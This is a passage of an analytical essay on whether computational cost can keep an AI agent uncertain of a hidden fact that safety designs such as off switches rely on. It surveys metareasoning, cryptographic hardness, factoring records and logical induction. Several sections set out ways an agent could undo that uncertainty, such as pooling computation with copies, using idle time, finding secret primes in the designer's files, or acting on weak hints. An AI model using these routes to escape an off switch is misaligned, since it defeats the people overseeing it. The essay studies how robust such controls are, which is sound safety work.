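Trying the lock on a real safe is observation, so the combination isn't strictly a logical fact. But the agent could instead have an encrypted file with a 40-digit key and a way to recognise the correct key. The numbers would be the same, and finding the key would require only calculation. A designer who looked for leaks by checking the probability the agent assigned to each secret would see no change, even though the secret was now a million times easier to find.

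Information about methods has the same effect. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that gets 10 for a right answer about primality and 1 for passing, and that has no good test it can finish in time. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent can't expect to get much more than 1. Telling it about a reliable test that finishes in time is worth close to 9, although the test's description contains no information about whether the particular number is prime.

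Halpern and Pass also give an example in which cost works as a designer would want. An agent gets 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant multiplies two large primes, gives the agent the product, and promises to reveal the number if the agent can find the primes. For an agent that can compute for free, this conversation is worth 99, since it raises the expected payoff from 1 to 100. If finding the primes costs more than the prize, the conversation is worth nothing or almost nothing.

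### Deciding whether to think

An agent has to estimate both V and c to compare them, and that takes computation too. The agent could also consider how much effort to put into the estimates, then how much to put into that question, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses this regress to argue that metareasoning can't adequately describe an agent with limited resources, because each level that accounts for the computation used by the level below uses more computation itself. Halpern and Pass acknowledge the difficulty. Their agent simply has a probability for events such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, although it would need to compute that probability somehow.

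In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) study agents that repeatedly choose between acting on their current plan and spending time to improve it, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that finding the best balance is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem, but it still takes appreciably more computation. The procedure in their proof may also need to run the planner to completion, and by then there is no reason to ask whether planning was worthwhile.

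The usual reply is to stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation and accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), remarks that designers will have to limit the effort spent on metareasoning. *Defeasible Decisions* also accepts that the highest level of reasoning won't be optimal. A popular rule is to judge each step of a calculation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), used it in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. They also showed that the rule's assumption does not hold in general.

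The rule can go wrong when an agent is computing a digit of pi. Suppose the calculation takes 100 steps at $5 each, only the last step reveals the digit's parity, and the payoffs are the same as in the primality example. The full calculation is worth doing, because it costs $500 and V is $999. But an agent that judges each step as if it were the last will see a $5 cost and no benefit in the first step, so it will never start, however high the stakes are.

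*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the correct rule for a calculation with a maximum length. Let W_d be what the agent gets if it stops after d steps, F_d the best it can do from that point on, and k the cost of a step. Then

F_d = max{W_d, F_(d+1) − k}.

The agent should continue if the best later outcome justifies the cost of reaching it, even if the next step is useless by itself. In the example, the agent gets $1 if it stops immediately and $1,000 − $500 = $500 if it finishes, so it should finish.

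Under this rule, money already spent doesn't count. An agent facing 300 steps at $5 each won't begin, because $1,500 is more than the answer is worth. But if it gets the results of the first 150 steps, perhaps because another agent did them for another purpose, it has only $750 left to pay and should finish the calculation.

A designer could keep an agent from computing such a digit, whatever the stakes, by building it to consider only one step at a time. But this protection would depend entirely on the agent planning badly, so anyone who improved its planning would remove it.

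In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian give a more principled reply to the regress. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed that agents maximize expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as finding the best deliberation for each decision, and object that this search may take an extremely large amount of computation. They instead ask which program would do best on a given machine across all the situations it will meet, a standard they call *bounded optimality*. If the designer settles this in advance, the agent can run the program without working out whether each computation is worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the compatible point that agents that already reason well will probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, but can do better with a moderate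 amount than with either.

For a digit of pi, the regress isn't much of an obstacle. The agent knows the algorithm, so it can estimate the number of steps and work out V from the payoffs. It can see, without knowing the digit, that a calculation costing $1,200 isn't worth doing for a gain of $999. An open conjecture is harder, since the agent may have no idea how long a proof would be or whether one exists.

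### Using, sharing and waiting for an answer

So far the answer has been useful for only one decision, but an agent that faces several questions about the same number can calculate once and remember the result. With m questions, knowing the answer is worth 999m dollars, so the $1,500 method that was too expensive for one question is worth using for two. Horvitz suggested that systems might store results that they need often or in emergencies. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise treats a stored result's usefulness in later decisions as part of the reason to construct it, and *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a demanding step whose benefits accumulate over the agent's remaining time.

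Agents can also share the cost of the computation. If two agents each face one question about the number, neither will pay $1,500 alone, but both gain if they pay $750 each. They may fail to agree, since each would prefer the other to pay. A designer can't rely on that failure, especially if the agents are copies of one system with the same goals. If anyone publishes the answer, the others only have to look it up.

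Computing for longer often means delaying a decision, which can do harm. Horvitz and colleagues describe a computer that must advise whether to put a 75-year-old woman with sudden breathing difficulties on a ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, she faces a long hospital stay and a higher risk of pneumonia. If she needs one and doesn't get it, she may have a cardiac arrest. In their tests on a 1980s computer, the range of possible values for the probability of a condition halved about every 36 seconds. Computing for longer would give a more precise estimate, but the patient might get worse in the meantime. The range could also fall entirely on one side of the threshold for treatment well before the calculation was complete, and further precision would then not change the decision.

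An agent gives up much less by doing a calculation when nobody is waiting for the result. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that agents use idle time to study how well their reasoning methods perform, so that they can later choose between them quickly. An agent could also use that time to work on a hidden fact. The amount of computation required is therefore a better barrier to knowing the fact when the agent has a minute to decide than when it has a year.

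In the wager on pi, a designer can require the agent to commit before it has time to calculate. But a robot with an off switch may work for years, with idle periods between tasks. If U depends on a general fact about what people value, the robot can use the answer in every later decision and share it with other robots.

### What has to stay fixed

If the agent expects to use the answer m times, and each use is worth V, it declines the calculation when the computational cost c is greater than mV. Cost can therefore keep a particular agent ignorant of a particular fact, but only while c remains greater than mV.

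A designer can limit the size of each bet and the number of decisions that depend on the fact. They can also choose a new fact for every decision, so that no answer is useful twice, although the agent can still reuse a faster method if it finds one. The designer has less control over hardware prices, the discovery of better algorithms, and any hints or partial results the agent gets from others. MacFie notes that the set of affordable calculations may grow over time as costs come down.

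The agent also has to care about what its computation uses. In Halpern and Pass's model, the agent's own utility depends partly on the complexity of its computation. If somebody else pays for the hardware, and the agent's goals give no weight to the money or time it uses, then c is zero for the agent. It will do any calculation it has the resources for that might improve its decision.

Training can lead an agent to compute less when computation is penalized. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), agents learning to play video games received a penalty for every decision, and the experimenters varied its size over a hundredfold range. The agents made fewer decisions per second when the penalty was high, and came closer to 12 per second as it approached zero.

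The evidence is less encouraging for reasoning models, which are language models that generate intermediate text before answering. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that the number of points each question is worth has only a weak effect on how these models divide a shared budget of text between questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person who fails quickly may have judged that more work wasn't worthwhile. A person and a model could expect the same improvement from another step and still value it differently. If a system keeps working however large the penalty for computation, a designer can't use the penalty to stop it and would have to limit the computation it can do.

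## How hard can one fact be made, and how long does the difficulty last?

An agent leaves a fact uncomputed only while computing it would take more time and memory than the answer is worth to the agent. So a designer who wants to keep the agent from knowing a particular fact would like a guarantee that the fact is hard to compute. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has theorems that resemble this guarantee, but none of them applies to a single fact.

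### Families of questions

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which informally means that a computer with more time can solve more problems. For example, a Turing machine can solve some problems in n² steps that no Turing machine can solve in n steps, where n is the length of the input.

The proof constructs a hard problem, which is roughly to take the text of a program P, run P on that text for up to n² steps, and give the opposite of P's answer. Suppose a much faster program F could do this for every P. Given its own text, F would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no such F exists.

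This result doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture, which is rare in complexity theory. But the "problem" is an infinite list of questions, and one program has to answer all of them. The theorem implies only that every fast program fails on some question in the list, so a fast program might still get nearly all of them right. If the only question is whether the digit of pi in position 10^100 is even, then either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program, as MacFie observed of any problem with one input. A designer can't avoid this by using a million facts instead of one, because some program contains a table of the million answers.

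The amount of computation a problem requires can be ill-defined even for an infinite family of questions. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs.

A designer can guard against the trivial programs by choosing the fact at random from a very large family, after the agent has been built. No program of reasonable size contains the answers to most of 2^100 questions. The difficulty then depends on how many of the questions a program of limited size and speed can answer, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't settle that. No one has proved that factoring large numbers, or any other problem cryptographers rely on, is hard in most of the cases they use. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in the field. The evidence that these problems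 are hard is that many capable people have looked for fast methods and failed to find any.

### Programs that nobody can write down

Cryptographers have the same trouble with single facts. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 160 bits. They call it *collision resistant* if nobody can find two messages with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more messages than outputs. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program that prints one of these pairs must therefore exist too. So when people describe the hash function SHA-1 as collision resistant, they must mean that no human knows such a program. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about SHA-512.

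The traditional solution is to define a large family of hash functions and pick one with a random, public key. A program that contains a collision for one key is then useless for most others. Rogaway finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't describe what people do. The designers of SHA-1 published one function and never claimed to have drawn it at random from a family.

Rogaway prefers to change the theorems. A traditional security theorem has the form "if an effective attack on this protocol exists, then an effective way to find collisions exists". For a single hash function this is worthless, since the second half is always true. Rogaway's version contains an explicit procedure for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol therefore knows how to find a collision, so if nobody can find collisions, nobody can break the protocol. In a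 stronger form of the theorem, the procedure only has to run the attack, which could be inside a sealed device whose workings nobody knows.

The designer of an agent could try for a similar result. Suppose someone proved that any agent able to find X could be used as a black box to factor a certain 2,048-bit number. We could then be as confident that the agent doesn't know X as we are that it can't factor the number, and people have studied factoring intensively for decades. We don't seem to have comparable evidence that a distant digit of pi is hard to compute. Far fewer people have looked for a fast method, and no well-studied problem is known to become easy if they find one.

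But Rogaway's approach depends on what people know. Failed attempts by human mathematicians are good evidence about what humans know, but weaker evidence about an agent that may reason better. Human ignorance can also end suddenly. In 2017, ten years after Rogaway's paper, researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published a collision in SHA-1, and anyone could then write the short program even though the function hadn't changed.

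### The energy needed to try every key

Physics seems to offer a firmer limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Near 3 kelvin, which is about the temperature of empty space, this comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−23 joules.

Suppose that an agent can find X only by trying every key of a cipher, and that it erases just one bit for each key. For keys of 128 and 256 bits, the search costs

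2^128 × 2.9 × 10^−23 ≈ 10^16 joules,

2^256 × 2.9 × 10^−23 ≈ 3 × 10^54 joules.

A large (one-gigawatt) power station produces the first amount in about four months. The laws of physics therefore don't rule out finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but current hardware makes it impractical. At 10^−11 joules per trial, roughly what a Bitcoin-mining chip uses to compute a hash, the search would consume as much energy as the whole world currently uses in five million years.

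The second amount is more than ten million times the energy released by converting the sun's entire mass, which is about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. The digit of pi in position 10^100 looks even harder to compute. The standard methods take at least about 10^100 steps, and with one erasure per step they would use millions of times the mass-energy of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

These figures leave out several things. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can keep its intermediate results and later clear them by running the calculation backwards. This takes more memory and time, but in principle it can make the heat arbitrarily small.

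A quantum computer could also search in fewer steps by using Grover's algorithm, which finds a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key in about 2^128. The threat is limited because the steps must run one after another. At 10 microseconds a step, 2^64 steps take almost six million years. Dividing the search among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take nearly six thousand years. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that Grover's algorithm is no danger to Bitcoin's proof of work, which is a search for suitable hash outputs.

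The most important omission is that the agent may not have to search at all. Factoring a 2,048-bit number by testing every possible divisor could take as many as 2^1024 trials, and the energy bound for that is enormous, but nobody who wanted the factors would do it that way. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each erasure, but it doesn't determine how many erasures the best method needs. Likewise, the figure of 10^100 steps for the digit of pi applies only to the methods people have found so far.

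### Forty quadrillion years

Predictions of how long particular calculations would take go back about fifty years, and we can compare some of them with what happened. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* published a coded message from the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, with a $100 prize for decoding it. The solver had to factor a 129-digit number, RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. He assumed a machine that could multiply two numbers of that size and reduce the result in a billionth of a second.

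Atkins, Graff and colleagues found the factors in April 1994. About 600 volunteers ran their program on more than 1,600 machines for a little under 220 days, and a parallel computer then spent 45 hours combining the results. The secret message is the title of their paper on the work, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*.

Rivest couldn't remember how he had arrived at his estimate. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he had in mind a method that needs about 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications, and miscounted the zeros. If so, the correct figure would have been 4 quadrillion years, which is still far too high. His main error was to assume that methods wouldn't improve. According to Atkins and colleagues, his imaginary machine would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months with the elliptic curve method, which was unknown in 1977. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than his estimate,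 on the same hardware.

Predictions for a known method were much more accurate. Factoring a 116-digit number with the quadratic sieve, the method later used to factor RSA-129, had taken about 400 mips years. (A mips year is the work done in a year by a computer that executes a million instructions per second.) From this, researchers predicted that a 120-digit number would take 950 mips years, and it took 825. Extrapolating again gives about 4,200 for RSA-129, and Atkins and colleagues estimated that it actually took between 4,000 and 6,000.

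They also estimated that factoring a 512-bit number, which has 155 digits, would take at least 500,000 mips years. But they warned that this estimate assumed an old algorithm, and that the experience of 1977 had shown it was better not to make firm predictions. Five years later, a team factored a 512-bit number in about 8,000 mips years using a newer algorithm, the number field sieve. Scientific American's *Record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports a later 232-digit factorization, and by 2020 the record was 250 digits.

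A designer can therefore get a decent estimate of how much computation a particular program would need. But when the agent wants to know X, it will use the best program available to it, which may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

### A puzzle for 35 years

If better methods are the main danger, a designer could look for a calculation that nobody can shorten. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes one such attempt. In 1999 the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT filled a time capsule for its 35th anniversary. The laboratory would open it after 35 years, or when someone solved a puzzle that Rivest had designed to take about that long.

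The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle takes roughly 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished the squarings on 15 April 2019, fifteen years early. His computer took three years and three months, averaging about 780,000 squarings a second. A team that programmed a reconfigurable chip to do only the squarings finished the following month, after two months of computation at about 15 million squarings a second.

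The puzzle's difficulty held up better than RSA-129's. As far as anyone knows, nobody skipped any squarings, and the estimate was wrong only because each squaring became so much faster. But an agent that started with the second team's hardware would have learned the answer in two months instead of 35 years. Rivest has since set a new puzzle that he expects to take at least 15 years.

### Primes and digits of pi

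Questions that look equally hard can differ greatly in difficulty. Proving that a 100-digit number is prime by trial division requires testing divisors up to 10^50, which would take more than 10^33 years at a billion divisions a second. In the 1970s, mathematicians found randomized tests that answer the question almost instantly, with as small a chance of error as the user wants. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a method that is always correct and whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits.

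These tests can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. A laptop can now tell whether N is prime in a fraction of a second, but finding the last digit of N's smallest prime factor is still infeasible if N is the product of two large enough primes. Before the 1970s, a designer might have thought that the answers to these two questions were about equally good hidden variables.

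Digits of pi have changed less. Until 1995, the known methods found a distant digit by computing all the digits before it. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe then published the formula

π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)],

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. To find the hexadecimal (base 16) digit after the first n places, one multiplies everything by 16^n and discards the whole numbers. For each term up to k = n, this requires only the remainder when 16^(n−k) is divided by 8k + 1 or a similar small number, and repeated squaring gives that remainder quickly. The later terms are tiny, so a few of them are enough.

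The calculation needs very little memory, and many machines can share the terms. In 2010 Tsz-Wo Sze of Yahoo used 1,000 computers for 23 days to find the two-quadrillionth binary digit of pi. A designer therefore could not rely on a shortage of memory, or on the work being impossible to divide, to keep the agent from learning the digit.

The number of terms still grows in proportion to n, so the digit at position 10^100 remains infeasible to compute with this formula. The formula works for digits in base 16 or base 2 but not for decimal digits, for which the known extraction methods are slower. The parity of a distant decimal digit is therefore still a better logical coin than a distant binary digit, but only because no one has found an equally fast method for decimal digits.

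### Factoring with a quantum computer

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Nobody has built one big enough to factor RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, so researchers can compare estimates of the size needed only with later estimates. They usually measure size in physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Many of these qubits serve only to correct errors in the others.

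*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimated number of qubits multiplied by running time to a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same hardware assumptions and cut the number of qubits by a factor of 20, but with a longer running time. Two later proposals, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), reached lower numbers by assuming different hardware.

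| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | About a month | Links between distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1 |

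Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce his figure by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Less than a year later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* achieved that reduction by changing them. Babbush and colleagues, who work with Gidney at Google, are cautious about this design. It would connect each qubit to ten others, and it uses error-correcting codes that nobody has simulated extensively or can yet decode efficiently. They think a simpler machine with more qubits may be easier to build.

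The lowest figure in the table comes from a paper whose authors mostly work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops this type of qubit. The paper assumes that a qubit goes about a hundred years without flipping, which is far longer than anyone has measured. It estimates that the machine would need around 45,000 qubits if a qubit flipped about once an hour.

The calculation is getting shorter too. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, revised Gidney's circuit so that it stores intermediate results instead of recomputing them, and looks up table entries for several primes at once. Their circuits use 15% to 46% fewer Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time, than the best versions of Gidney's circuit that fit in the same number of error-corrected qubits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One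 Billion Toffolis*, report a reduction of up to 78.6% from Gidney's baseline, using circuits they found with a search driven by a large language model. This matters to a designer who hides a fact from an AI system, because similar systems are already helping to find shortcuts.

Published estimates may also become a less reliable guide. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking the elliptic curve cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies would take fewer than 500,000 qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate. They withhold the circuits so that attackers can't use them, and publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the circuits exist without revealing them. If others withhold even the estimates, a designer who follows the literature won't know how much easier the calculation has become.

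### Ciphers that have lasted

Some estimates have held up. When the United States adopted the cipher DES in 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a $20 million machine could try all of its 56-bit keys in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 80 in 21 years, no more than one would expect from cheaper chips. Cryptographers found cleverer attacks on DES, but these needed so much data that trying every key remained the practical choice.

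Its successor, AES, has been a standard since 2001. The best published attack on the full version with 128-bit keys takes about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128, so a quarter of a century of study has cut the work of breaking it by a factor of only about four. Nobody has published a collision in the full SHA-256 hash function, which is about the same age. People broke small RSA keys as factoring improved, but no one has publicly factored a 2,048-bit key, and Pappalardo and colleagues note that no known method would let an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time.

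AES and SHA-256 may have lasted because they scramble their inputs with as little usable pattern as their designers could manage. RSA needs a mathematical structure that lets the key's owner decrypt messages, and attackers can exploit the same structure. Lengthening an AES key from 128 to 256 bits makes the cipher somewhat slower to use but squares the number of keys an attacker has to try. Finding a digit of pi ten times further out, by contrast, takes about ten times as much computation for everyone, including anyone who has to find the answer for the problem's designer.

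The record of these two is good evidence, but we remember them partly because they survived. The hash function MD5 was in wide use for years before researchers published collisions in 2004, and they later found collisions for SHA-1 too. Babbush and colleagues argue that estimates of the resources needed for an attack can't fall forever, and that those for RSA may be closer to the minimum because people have studied it for longer. That is plausible, but nobody knows where the minimum is.

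Cryptographers don't need to know when a cipher will fail, because they can replace it before then. Gidney supports a draft plan from the American standards agency NIST to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but writes that he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow". Some things can't be moved to a new cipher in time. Babbush and colleagues cite more than 1.7 million bitcoins protected by an early type of script. Many of the owners have lost their keys, so those coins will stay under the old cryptography until somebody breaks it.

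A hidden variable fixed when an agent is built is in much the same position as those coins. If the designer can replace X whenever it becomes too easy to compute, each fact has to stay hard only until the next replacement. But if an off switch depends on what people value, the designer can't replace that question with a harder one, since people would still value the same things.

### Facts that no calculation settles

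A designer could try to leave this race by choosing a fact that no amount of computation would reveal. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is another theorem about an infinite family. For any one program and input, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is again correct, and in many cases a person can see at a glance which one it is.

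The designer needs a particular statement X that the agent's axioms neither prove nor refute. If the agent is confined to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and those axioms are consistent, X can be the statement that they are consistent. Premise 2 of the objection, that X follows from what the agent has, is then false. But this works only while the agent remains confined to those axioms. The stronger axioms of set theory, which mathematicians use every day, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A capable agent would have good reasons to adopt them, so the designer would have to stop it from accepting any axiom that settles X.

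An agent that can't prove a statement may still be nearly sure of it. Most mathematicians, for example, are extremely confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In the wager with Omega, the agent agrees to pay only if it gives the winning case a probability above 1/101. Few agents would agree if they won only when someone discovered a contradiction in arithmetic.

Suppose Omega promises $10,000 if arithmetic is inconsistent and asks for $100 if it is consistent. If there is a contradiction, a long enough search will find it, and Omega can pay. If there isn't one, the search never ends, and Omega never learns that it is entitled to the $100. Omega could adopt stronger axioms and accept their proof of consistency, but then the agent could do the same.

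### The designer's dilemma

If payoffs depend on X, something must be able to work out X. Omega does this in the wager, and the human does it in the off-switch game. The designer therefore wants a fact that the agent can't work out but somebody else can.

The simplest arrangement is to give Omega a faster computer than the agent's, so that Omega can compute the millionth digit of pi and the agent can't. This works as long as Omega has this advantage, but the designer can't count on that if the agent keeps gaining computing power.

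One can also start from the answer and build a difficult question around it. Rivest made the number n in his puzzle by multiplying two secret primes, p and q. After t squarings, the solver has 2 raised to the power 2^t. Someone who knows the primes can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and get the same result modulo n. With p = 11 and q = 23, for example, ten squarings give an exponent of 1,024, which the shortcut reduces to 144. For the real puzzle, Rivest needed a few thousand multiplications to get an answer that takes someone without the primes about 80 trillion.

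This gives the designer a lead that doesn't depend on having better hardware. But the agent's ignorance now depends on a secret as well as on the difficulty of the calculation. If the agent finds the primes in the designer's files, it can use the same shortcut. It can also get them by factoring n, so the estimates for quantum computers matter for time-lock puzzles as well as for codes. Destroying the primes afterwards keeps the agent from finding them in the files but not from factoring n, and whatever makes the payments still has to store the answer.

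Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can verify the factors of a number by multiplying them, so Omega could offer a bet on the last digit of the smaller factor without knowing the factors, then wait for someone to bring them. But it can't pay anyone until somebody has factored the number, and the agent may have the most to gain from doing so.

Waiting for the answer is less of a problem if the agent has to be ignorant only until it decides. The designer could choose a calculation that nobody has done, require a decision today, and settle the bet when the result arrives next year. A puzzle like Rivest's would work well here because using more machines doesn't solve it sooner, although the designer should allow a wide margin for faster chips and make sure nobody has kept the primes, which provide a shortcut to the answer.

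An off switch can't work this way, because people have to be able to judge the robot's proposals when it makes them. If they rely on a calculation to do so, the result is in their heads or their records while the robot is still supposed to be uncertain, and learning a result someone else has already calculated usually takes very little computation.

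## Can an agent learn the answer without doing the calculation?

If a calculation takes too much computation, an agent can't be certain of the result, but it may still be able to guess it. Omega's wager fails once the agent is confident enough that it is in the losing case, even if it isn't certain. Some very long calculations have answers that are easy to guess, so a designer needs a fact that is hard to guess as well as hard to compute.

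### How good a guess has to be

Suppose an agent gains G in the winning case, loses L in the losing case, and gives the winning case a probability of p. Agreeing is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

With Omega's $10,000 prize and $100 payment, the agent agrees if it thinks the probability that the digit is odd is above about 1%. If the prize were only $110, that threshold would be 100/210, or about 47.6%. An agent that thought odd and even equally likely would still agree, for an expected gain of $5. But if someone who is right 53% of the time told it that the digit was even, its probability for odd would fall to 47%, and it would refuse.

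| Design | Stakes | The agent stops cooperating when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's wager | Gain $10,000 or lose $100 | 99% sure that it will lose |
| The same wager with a smaller prize | Gain $110 or lose $100 | 52.4% sure that it will lose |
| The paperclip maximizer's bargain | Gain 10^20 paperclips or give up 10^10 | 99.99999999% sure that it will be in control |
| Off switch, with a human who is wrong 5% of the time | An action worth +10 or −10 | 95% sure that the action is good |

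A hint that always revealed the digit's parity would carry one bit of information. A hint that is equally reliable for both parities needs to carry less than 0.002 bits to break the $110 wager, but about 0.92 bits to break the $10,000 wager.

A designer who can afford a large prize can therefore make a wager very resistant to guessing. In a straight bet, a larger prize doesn't give the agent more reason to calculate, because calculating first is worth $50 for any prize above $100. The off switch is harder to protect this way because its threshold depends on how often the human makes mistakes.

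An agent may also look for weak hints. Suppose a hint about the $110 wager is right 55% of the time, and Omega leaves the hint unchanged when it works out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. If the hint points to "odd", agreeing is worth 0.55 × $110 − 0.45 × $100 = $15.50. If it points to "even", agreeing would lose $5.50 on average, so the agent refuses. Overall, the agent expects to gain $7.75, compared with $5 if it ignores the hint. An agent that would pay to avoid computing the digit could therefore still want to know whether the digit is probably odd or even.

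### Answers that leak early

Some calculations give no clue to the answer until they are almost complete. In the 1995 formula for distant binary digits of pi, each term shifts the total by a fraction that looks arbitrary. As far as anyone knows, an agent that has added all but a few of the terms can't guess the digit any better than one that hasn't started.

A different question is whether even digits outnumber odd ones among the first 10^20 decimal digits of pi. The obvious way to be sure is to count them all. But if the digits behave like coin tosses, the parity that leads after 1% of the count will win about 53% of the time, and the parity that leads halfway will win about 75% of the time. An agent that has done 1% of the work can therefore already guess well enough, on average, to beat the $110 wager. The $10,000 wager is much harder to beat. Even halfway through, only about one count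 in fifty would have a large enough lead to make the agent 99% sure.

A shortcut can also reveal one feature of an answer and leave the rest hidden. Let q be a large prime and g a number whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to q − 1 when divided by q. If q is well chosen, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find x from the remainder of g^x. But anyone can tell whether x is even by raising that remainder to the power (q − 1)/2 and dividing by q again. The new remainder is 1 if x is even and q − 1 if it is odd. In a small example with q = 11, g = 2 and x = 6, the remainder of 2^6 is 9, and 9^5 = 59,049 leaves a remainder of 1. If a designer used the parity of x as a logical coin, an agent could work out the result this way, even though finding x itself is infeasible.

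Cryptographers have long known about this gap. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* notes that such a function need not hide everything about its input. Even if it hides each bit, some combination of all the bits may be easy to compute. *A quantum Goldreich-Levin theorem with cryptographic applications* suggests there could be a one-way function for which an efficient algorithm guesses each input bit correctly three times out of four. That accuracy would be enough to break the $110 wager but not the $10,000 one.

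### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time should guess. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. If the reasoner gives "this digit is even" a probability of 50%, anyone can buy that share from it, or sell one to it, for 50 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

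The traders in this market are computer programs. On day n, a trader uses the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell, and its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of n. One trader might use the fact that two statements are equivalent and buy whichever is cheaper. Another might trade on a pattern it has detected in the outputs of some program.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes a proof on day 20, the trader has risked at most about $10, and it makes 50 cents every day from then on.

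A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit, which is a weaker requirement than the ban on Dutch books. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that the exact limit on the traders' running time isn't crucial to the definition.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard. It gradually combines all the possible traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which that trader wouldn't trade. For such prices to exist, traders have to respond gradually to price changes. Otherwise no price would work for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents everyone would buy it, and at 50 cents or more everyone would sell. If traders respond gradually, there is a price at which nobody trades.

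### What a logical inductor learns, and when

The price of every statement eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of a provable statement approaches $1, and that of a disprovable statement approaches zero. A logical inductor will therefore become practically certain of any given digit of pi. This supports the objection's premise that X can be derived with enough resources, but it doesn't imply that the inductor has a shortcut. The theorem doesn't limit how long the price takes to settle, so it could stay near 50 cents until the calculation is complete.

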